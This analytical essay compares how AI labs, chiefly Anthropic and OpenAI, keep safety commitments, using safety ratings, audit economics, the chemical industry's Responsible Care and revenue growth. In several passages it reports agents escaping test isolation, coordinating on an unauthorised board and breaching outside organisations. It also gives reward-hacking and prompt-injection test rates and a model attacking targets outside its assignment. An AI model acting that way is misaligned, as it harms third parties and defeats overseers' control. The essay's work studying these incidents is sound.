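If the companies copied the exception from one another, the lab founded over safety may have started it, and its final version borrowed Google DeepMind's idea of recommendations for everyone. Alternatively, three companies under the same pressure arrived at the same solution independently. The dates don't show which happened. Either way, the conditions that made it attractive to copy a promise also made it attractive to copy the exception, which is easier to adopt.

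### Anthropic on the six signs of drift

The theory of how sects become churches suggested six signs to look for in a lab. The evidence for Anthropic is mixed on each of them.

| Sign | Evidence of drift | Evidence against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later generations | About 13 people from OpenAI in a staff of 5,300 | All seven founders in senior jobs | Strong pressure, weaker at the top |
| A stake in the status quo | Huge computing commitments; staff wealth in listed shares | Founders pledged 80% of their wealth to charity and can outvote investors | Strong pressure |
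| Professional leaders | Directors from Netflix, Novartis and the White House | Founders still run the company | Weak |
| Relaxed rules | Pledge to pause dropped; several rules loosened near their deadlines | Limits on military use kept; new reports and powers for the Trust | Clear drift |
| Doctrine without practice | Capability work central to the business plan | Classifiers, restricted releases and pauses | Unclear |
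| New dissenters | Public resignations in 2026 | No stricter lab founded | Weak |

It is unclear how well Anthropic has kept its founding commitments in practice, because it doesn't publish the share of its computing power or staff time that goes to safety. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and the company promises to grade itself on them. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of these goals by launching research projects on extreme security and completing an internal report on data retention. Both goals were to start or finish a piece of work, which is easier than making a model safe.

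The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Outsiders' backgrounds can strengthen or weaken a lab's commitment to safety. Drug companies, for example, have long experience of proving that products are safe before selling them.

In a sect, later generations press reluctant elders to relax the rules, but at Anthropic the people who made the pledge were in charge when the company dropped it. Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Jared Kaplan, another founder, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The order of events does appear to fit the theory, since the staff grew first, then the rules loosened, and public dissent followed.

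That, and the similar changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make competition a better explanation than dilution by new staff. If competition is the cause, Anthropic should tighten its rules once its rivals show that they have tightened theirs, as version 3 commits it to doing for its most capable models. If the company has instead come to depend on growth, it will find reasons to doubt its rivals' evidence.

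## Whether outsiders reward displayed safety or actual practice

Rival labs, customers, recruits, investors and regulators can respond only to what a lab lets them see. A hospital that pays for access to a model can read the lab's safety policy but can't watch the lab decide whether to launch, and investors get a prospectus. Recruits often learn more because they have friends inside, though a friend may know only one team. If these groups favour careful labs, they select for displayed safety, and for actual safety practice only to the extent that the two go together.

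### When a signal stays honest

In economics and biology, a signal is something visible that others take as evidence of a hidden quality. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used the example of education to show that a signal can be reliable if it is harder on people who lack the quality than on people who have it. The demands of strict churches work this way, since half-hearted members mind them more than committed ones do.

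Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab would each gain 5, in extra sales and better recruits, if outsiders thought it was careful. Publishing a safety policy costs either lab 1. An outside audit costs either lab 2 in fees and staff time, but the careless lab must also spend 8 fixing what the auditors find before it can pass.

| Signal | Cost to careful lab | Cost to careless lab | Who sends it for a reward of 5 |
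|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Outside audit | 2 | 10 | Only the careful lab |

The careless lab gains 4 by publishing a policy and would lose 5 by taking the audit. Outsiders can therefore tell the labs apart by whether they take the audit, but not by whether they publish a policy.

Outsiders may notice that careless labs publish policies too, and give policies less credit. If half the labs with policies are careful, a policy might earn a lab 2.5 instead of 5. Publishing is still worthwhile at 2.5, so both labs continue. It stops being worthwhile only when fewer than one in five of the labs that publish are careful, so every lab can have a policy even when having one is little evidence that a lab is careful.

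The audit's value depends on the size of the reward and how often the auditors find problems. If the reward rose to 12, the careless lab would take the audit, but it would have to fix its problems to pass, so it would become safer. If the reward stays at 5 and the auditors find the problems only 30% of the time, the careless lab expects to pay 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4, which is less than the reward. It takes the audit and usually passes without fixing anything. At that reward, the audit separates the two labs only if the chance of finding the problems is above 37.5%.

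Many of the labs' public statements are as easy to make as the policy. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each said they would support the option of slowing or pausing work on the most advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), their support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause or end it. A lab that never meant to slow down could have safely made the same statement, so the statements don't show which labs are sincere.

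### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its summer 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. FLI averaged their grades on a scale where a C is worth 2 points and an A is worth 4.

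| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall, summer 2026 | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Overall, winter 2025 | 35 | C+ | C+ | C |

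Meta came next with a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic leads its parent, OpenAI, overall, and its lead is largest in governance, where the indicators cover company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. The two labs got the same letter grade for risk assessment, where FLI asked the experts to judge tests that companies had carried out rather than their stated commitments. FLI puts OpenAI slightly ahead there because OpenAI tests for more kinds of risk and uses more outside testers.

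Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks that test the models themselves. All four are in the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade. If the experts weighted that domain's nine indicators equally, the benchmarks would account for about 7% of a company's score. Adding the indicators that depend heavily on news reports and public records, such as past incidents, military work and lobbying, raises the share to about 17%. The rest comes from what companies publish or tell the Future of Life Institute, which acknowledges that it can't verify those claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

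Anthropic's lead over OpenAI hardly changes if we leave out information sharing, the domain that most directly rewards publication, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't lead merely because it publishes more. Based on the letter grades, its average would fall from 2.55 to 2.40 and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 1.98. But some indicators measure agreement with FLI as much as safety. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, though a careful lab could decline to sign it.

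Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause between the two editions. One reviewer wrote that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework, and its overall grade didn't change. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the dropped pledge. Still, a lab that cares about its rating would have learned that it could give up its most demanding promise with little effect on its grade.

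Over a longer period, grades have risen and then stalled. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum on the institute's 2024 edition, in which Anthropic got a C and the five other companies got D+ or lower. OpenAI had reached a C+ by winter 2025 but has since slipped back to a C. Part of the early rise may reflect companies learning what the raters look for.

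### Promises to the White House

A second kind of rating measures whether companies kept specific promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House, mostly in 2023. The commitments included having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, protecting trained models from theft and reporting on risks to society. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only if the company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

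The scores are based only on what companies chose to publish, not on news reports or leaks. The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements, about seven per company, so the one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is too small to mean anything.

The method scores some companies too low and others too high. A company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose how gets no credit for security, which may be why eleven companies scored zero on that commitment and the average was 17%. A company that makes no image or audio generators could get full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it.

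One indicator comes close to measuring safety practice. It covers whether a company gives its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse of its products, enough resources or authority to act. Only Google and Inflection had published enough to earn the point, so the safety-founded lab and its parent both missed it.

### Testing the models instead

Raters can test the models themselves instead of relying on company documents, but a good score on a safety test may only show that a model is capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks, compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that the two often rose together. A lab could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

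A newer set of tests partly avoids the problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the start-up Gray Swan launched in late 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. More capable models should be better at finding loopholes, so ability alone is unlikely to produce a good result on this benchmark.

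Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in that test. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

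Anthropic does well on these tests, but no better than the lab it came from. The results also describe finished products, and a model that rarely cheats may come from a lab with sound habits or from one that fixed this fault because customers complained.

| Rating | What the raters looked at | Share of the score that rests on what companies say |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Company documents, a survey, news reports, four benchmarks | Roughly 83–93% |
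| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own publications | 100% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | How models behave in tests | None |

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a longer test of whether displayed safety leads to safer practice. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of guiding principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

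The rules specified which procedures companies had to have but not how much pollution they had to cut. Members assessed themselves each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked pollution using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law had required from factories since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants until 1996, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

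Members of the programme started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved no faster. In King and Lenox's simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that compares each company with itself over time. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but the faster decline after 1989 came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it.

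Some researchers think Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental code, gave poor performers a "smoke screen". Before it, companies had responded to public pressure in different ways, which helped outsiders tell them apart. Once they adopted the same code, they looked alike. A code shared by every AI lab, or a voluntary accord they all sign, could have the same effect.

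The chemical companies shared one bad reputation, whereas customers know OpenAI and Anthropic by name, so an AI lab has more to gain from being visibly better than its rivals. But no AI regulator publishes anything like the yearly count of toxic releases, without which King and Lenox would have had only the companies' own reports of their progress.

Their remedy was to have informed outsiders check companies and punish those that fell short. They cited the nuclear power industry's self-regulation body, which twice gave its assessments to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that impartial evaluation seemed necessary to such programmes. He also cited a federal government report crediting his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

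From 2005 the programme required members to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covers 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a moderate benefit. A likely reason for these results is that the programme's rules concerned procedures, so a certifier could confirm that a plant had a pollution plan without checking whether the plan worked.

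### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after break-ins. Both labs had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The break-ins gave outsiders the clearest chance to compare the labs' displayed safety with their practice.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI published the report alongside two by outside groups, METR and Redwood Research.

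METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that two of its named models and an internal one had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and that harmful software written by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

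Neither lab clearly handled disclosure better. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's case from the victim, but OpenAI then let other organisations investigate and publish. Anthropic announced its breaches itself, but about three months after the earliest one. Its announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

FLI's experts could not have taken any of this into account, because FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, when Anthropic's first breaches had already happened but were not yet public. OpenAI had the strongest risk assessment in that edition, and the following month its agents broke out of a test that was part of its risk assessment.

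Comparing labs by their public incident counts can be misleading, because a count depends on how many incidents happened, how many the lab noticed and how many it disclosed. Suppose a careful lab has 10 break-ins in a year, notices 8 and discloses all 8, while a careless lab has 30, notices 6 and discloses 2. The careless lab had three times as many break-ins but looks safer because it disclosed a quarter as many. King and Lenox had a similar worry about their pollution data, because members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier simply by reporting more accurately.

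Labs also differ in how often they run risky tests. A lab that never tests whether its agents can hack will have no break-ins to report from such tests, but will also know less about what its agents can do. The absence of similar reports from other labs is therefore hard to interpret.

A rate from a controlled test avoids some of these problems. The Next Web reported that in September the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute knew the number of runs and watched them all, so the result didn't depend on what OpenAI chose to disclose. But the rate describes the model without one of its safeguards, not the version customers use.

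Outsiders can also discourage disclosure. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. An investigation may well be justified, but if only the labs that disclose incidents get investigated, labs are better off keeping quiet. Disclosure is a useful signal only if hiding an incident hurts a lab more than admitting it.

### Surface or substance

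Some critics think safety at the labs is mostly for show. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers without what he considered a good explanation, Mowshowitz called the labs' safety culture broken and ranked that among the most important facts about the world (*AI #190*, 2026). FLI's report says the reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial behaviour or the laws those companies support. Anthropic isn't on that list, though FLI's reviewers criticised its military work and weaker commitments.

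The best evidence that labs' concern for safety is more than cosmetic is that they have made decisions that hurt their own business. Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude and lost the contract, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused valuable training work.

But these decisions were public, so they could also have won customers and recruits. The Pentagon case is especially hard to interpret because the limit Anthropic defended was hard to check. FLI cites reports linking Anthropic to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Asked about the company's possible role in the strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Outsiders can learn little about practice from even a sincere limit if the lab itself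 can't see what a customer does.

The best evidence of a lab's actual practice would be costly decisions that it had no reason to expect anyone to hear about, such as delaying a launch because of an ambiguous test result. Outsiders rarely learn of these except through former staff, leaks and court cases, which all tend to reveal bad decisions more than good ones. The public record is therefore biased toward the view that a lab's safety is mostly for show, so the case for that view is somewhat weaker than it looks. This doesn't mean that the hidden decisions are mostly good.

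Governments have not been lenient with Anthropic, the lab with the best safety reputation. According to FLI, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its public release in June. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The department seems to have responded to the models' capabilities rather than their developers' reputations.

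### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders would learn more about safety practice if some of them worked inside the labs. Embedded evaluators work there continuously, with access to unreleased models and internal records, whereas auditors usually come at set times to check particular things. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* (2026) that OpenAI has since announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluation.

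Continuous presence helps mainly by raising the chance of finding problems. In the earlier example, an auditor with a 30% chance of finding the careless lab's problems did not deter it. If an evaluator on site has the same 30% chance in each quarter, independently, the chance over the whole year is 76%. The careless lab's expected penalty would then be about 8, more than the reward of 5, so it would refuse.

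Evaluators inside a lab could also examine what happens before a model is released. FLI found that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and OpenAI said the testing finished only after broad internal use. The 2026 break-ins happened in tests, before customers were involved, so an audit limited to released products would have missed them.

Whether outside audits reward actual safety practice depends a lot on who pays the auditors and what they check. FLI notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay the outside testers of their models, and that other companies say little about whether their testers are free to publish. A careless lab that can choose its auditor will look for the one least likely to find anything. If the auditor checks only whether the lab follows its own written framework, a lab with a weak framework can pass every time, much as chemical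 companies could be certified without polluting less.

American policy is moving towards outside checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Six companies signed an accord on auditors in September, but it was voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a lab that missed the deadline. Three bills in Congress would go further, each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

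| Bill | Who would test models | Other main feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

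Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would reveal the most about what labs actually do, because its evaluators would not depend on the labs for their pay and would test models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. When they wrote, it had one Republican sponsor and the other two bills had none.

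When audits are voluntary, a refusal is a warning sign. Compulsory audits remove that sign, so outsiders learn only from the results. If the results stay secret, or if every lab passes, customers and recruits will be no better at telling labs apart than before. The power to block a release matters more in that case, because blocking a release penalises a careless lab even if customers don't care.

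Rivals could also inspect one another. In *AI #189* (2026), Mowshowitz mentions a prize of $5 million to $20 million from SFF, a funder of AI safety work, for helping labs do this. Competitors know where problems are likely to be and have a stronger reason to find them than an auditor who wants to be hired again. They also have reasons to exaggerate their findings and to use inspections to learn secrets, and antitrust law limits how far they can punish one another. But mutual inspection could supply the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's current policy requires before the company has to match their safety measures.

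## Measuring whether safety-founded labs outgrow their parents

If customers, recruits and investors reward whatever caution they can see in a lab, careful labs should grow faster than others. A lab's growth rate is

r = ln(N₁/N₀)/t

where N₀ and N₁ are its size at the start and end of a period, and t is the length of the period in years. The logarithm makes growth over successive periods add up. A lab that doubles in a year has an r of 0.69, and one that doubles in six months has an r of 1.39.

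Relative fitness here means one lab's r minus the other's over the same period. The periods have to match because demand for AI rises and falls for all labs at once. If Anthropic's r exceeds OpenAI's by 1, the ratio of Anthropic's size to OpenAI's increases by a factor of about 2.7 in a year.

N could be the lab's revenue, users, market value, headcount or model capability. It could also be the number of new labs that former staff have founded, which is the other sense of group fitness.

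### Revenue

Companies report revenue either as booked revenue, which accountants record for a period, or as a run rate, which scales recent sales up to a year. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. One strong month can therefore push the figure up sharply, and no outsider has verified it.

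Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it was $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's rose from $6 billion to over $20 billion that year. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026, and the company put it at about $81 billion a month later. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September and was unchanged at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

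Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter and almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

| Period | Measure | Anthropic's r | OpenAI's r | Gap |
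|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Run rate | 2.2 | 1.2 | +1.0 |
| January to September 2026 | Run rate | 2.8 | 1.2 | +1.5 |
| Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | Booked revenue | 2.5 | 1.1 | +1.4 |
| Second to third quarter 2026 | Booked revenue | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| After September 2026 | Run rate | 1.6 (October) | 0 (October and November) | +1.6 |

Anthropic gained a lot of ground on its parent in both of the longer comparisons, but the two labs grew at almost the same pace in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter alone would have suggested that Anthropic's growth advantage was gone, but it returned a month later.

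The answer also depends on the exact end date. In August Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which gives an r of 3.4 for the year to that point. By the end of September r for the year had dropped to 2.8, because growth had slowed to an r of about 0.5 over August and September. Booked revenue also suggests a slowdown. Third-quarter revenue annualises to $67.8 billion, roughly the pace of sales in mid-August, and the September run rate, which measures the pace about a month later, was only 5% higher.

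Anthropic's smaller size doesn't explain its faster growth well, even though a small company can multiply its sales more easily than a large one. OpenAI took all of 2025 to get from $6 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic started higher, at $9 billion at the end of 2025, and reached $47 billion by late May 2026.

In an interview for a December 2025 cover story, which Fortune (2026) later quoted, Dario Amodei said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. Anthropic's booked revenue had passed OpenAI's by the second quarter of 2026 at the latest, when OpenAI's sales were about $6.7 billion.

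Both sets of figures come from companies that were selling shares. Anthropic's booked revenue is more reliable because it appears in filings with the US securities regulator, where false figures would expose the company to lawsuits. OpenAI's revenue figures come from unnamed people describing what the company told investors during a fundraising round.

### How each lab counts cloud sales

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, which would have made its r for the year 1.7. Nine days later she corrected the figure to $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher number was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's accounting.

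Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through partners differently. When a customer buys $100 of Anthropic's AI through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion compared with the first half of 2025. Its total budget for sales, marketing and partnerships in that earlier period was $120 million, so partners must have received between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion in the first half of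 2026, or about 17% of revenue.

Subtracting the same share from Anthropic's September run rate gives this comparison:

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab's own | $71 billion | $50 billion |
| Everything customers pay | $71 billion | $68–70 billion |
| What is left after partners' fees | about $59 billion | $50 billion |

Anthropic leads on every method, but its lead ranges from almost nothing to 42%. The middle row is the least trustworthy because it implies that partners keep 26% to 29% of what OpenAI's customers pay, a far larger share than Anthropic's partners keep. OpenAI may sell more through partners or give them a larger cut, but the figure may also include sales that Anthropic wouldn't count. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites a CNBC source who said the figure included gross revenue from partnerships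 with companies like the chip maker Nvidia.

Growth rates are much less sensitive to the method. If partners took the same share of a lab's sales each period, the method would not affect r, because the share would appear in both N₁ and N₀ and cancel out. Anthropic's partners have taken a growing share, so the method makes some difference. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's r was 2.6 counting everything customers paid and about 2.5 after partners' fees. The old figure of 1.7 for OpenAI was wrong because it used one method for the start of the year and the other for September.

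### Other things to count

| What N counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | Anthropic |
| Paying customers | Over 11,900 organisations that each spend $100,000 or more a year | About 100 million ChatGPT subscribers | Depends on the market |
| Market value, November 2026 | $1.75 trillion after a day of trading | $1.25 trillion in a private round | Anthropic |
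| New labs | Mirendil, and one founder of Humans& | Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI |

OpenAI dominates among consumers. Its 100 million subscribers are 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so nearly 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott credits Claude with a solid base of business users but considers it "just not competitive" with consumers. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic.

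The safety-founded lab might therefore still seem far behind its parent to someone who cares about how AI affects ordinary people's lives, but it would seem ahead to someone who cares about which lab's models write more of the world's software.

Market value reflects what investors expect, and it moves quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly valued the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. A month earlier, OpenAI had hoped to raise money at a $1.4 trillion valuation but was now settling for $1.25 trillion. A small group of investors set OpenAI's price privately, so it is a weaker estimate than a stock exchange price.

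The growth formula doesn't work for the ability of a lab's models. Benchmark indexes have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score changes r even though the models are the same. A rise from 10 to 20 over a year gives an r of 0.69, but adding 100 to both scores lowers it to 0.09. It makes more sense to measure the lag, the number of months between the parent reaching a given score and the offspring matching it. If the lag turns negative, the offspring has overtaken its parent.

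Headcount is a better measure than revenue because a lab's revenue can grow much faster than the number of its employees who share its founders' views. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170%, to 5,300, in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is an exponential growth rate (r) of 1.0 per year, compared with 2.5 for revenue. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million.

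People often judge which of two labs researchers prefer by comparing how many move in each direction, but this can mislead because a lab that hires more will attract more people from everywhere. Anthropic grew from 2,000 staff to 5,300 over the year, so it must have hired at least 3,300 people. Suppose an invented rival started with 4,000 staff and hired 1,000. If nobody preferred either lab, we would expect the flow from each lab to be proportional to its starting staff multiplied by the other's hiring. The flow towards Anthropic would then be 6.6 times the flow away from it (4,000 × 3,300 compared with 2,000 × 1,000).

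Low turnover is no better a measure, because unvested shares also give people who don't care about the mission a reason to stay, and Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires.

The measures differ most for Safe Superintelligence. Its revenue is zero, so its r for revenue is undefined. It had raised $1 billion within four months of its founding and $8 billion by July 2026, which gives an r for money raised of about 1.1, almost the same as OpenAI's for revenue. But the total a lab has raised can never fall, so by this measure even a lab that was wasting the money would look steady or growing.

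OpenAI leads on new labs largely because its dissenters kept leaving to found them.

### Does competition select against careful labs?

Hendrycks's argument about AI systems is a reason to expect competition to eliminate safety-minded labs. If it does, a safety-founded lab should have a lower growth rate, r, than its less careful rivals.

Anthropic's pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025. Revenue still grew 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold with the pledge in force.

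However, Anthropic never announced a pause under the pledge, so the pledge may have held the company back very little. A fair test of the argument needs a case where caution did hold a lab back, and the closest is the work that both labs paused in the summer and autumn of 2026. After OpenAI suspended training of its latest models in September, its run rate stopped growing for two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections. This fits the argument, but a training pause mainly delays future models, so it should take longer to affect sales. OpenAI had also been cutting prices aggressively, which can hold revenue down even when usage rises. Anthropic had paused its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and its run rate rose 14% in October.

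A more modest version of the argument is that safety-founded labs may survive competition but drop the commitments that hinder them most. Anthropic's policy did change in that way, as did OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. But the argument can't be tested if a lab counts as careful only until it succeeds, because no successful lab could then be a counterexample. One way to avoid this problem is to rate each lab's caution in one year and measure its growth in the next.

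Selection also depends on differences between labs, and Anthropic and OpenAI differ little in displayed safety. Anthropic's share of their combined quarterly revenue rose from about 29% to 63% in the year to September 2026. That shift raised the revenue-weighted average of their summer Future of Life Institute grades from 2.39 to 2.52, or about an eighth of a letter grade. This calculation holds the grades fixed, so it leaves out drift.

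### Did safety cause Anthropic's growth?

Programming is the most obvious rival explanation for Anthropic's growth. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the biggest catalyst of that growth. Claude Code's revenue run rate had passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. If Anthropic's total run rate grew steadily between December and late May, it was about $15 billion in February, so Claude Code directly accounted for roughly a sixth. Coding as a whole brought in more, because many customers pay for Anthropic's models and build their own coding tools on them.

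Safety and coding may be linked, because a model that follows instructions and doesn't cheat on tests is both safer and more useful to programmers. But in Gray Swan's test of cheating, OpenAI's best model did better than Anthropic's. Such reliability might explain why both labs sell more to programmers than xAI does, but not why Anthropic outgrew OpenAI.

Customers who already used Claude account for most of Anthropic's revenue growth. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same period, so existing customers probably account for roughly two thirds of current revenue. A reputation for safety should matter most when a company chooses a supplier, and is much less likely to explain why a company that has already chosen Claude spends nine times as much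 on it.

Product quality may also explain the third-quarter slowdown, which Mowshowitz attributes to a period when Anthropic's models did worse in practical use compared with its rivals'. Users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, Claude Fable had data-retention problems, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in that quarter for seasonal reasons. Anthropic's safety reputation had not collapsed over those months, though the company did disclose its break-ins at the end of July.

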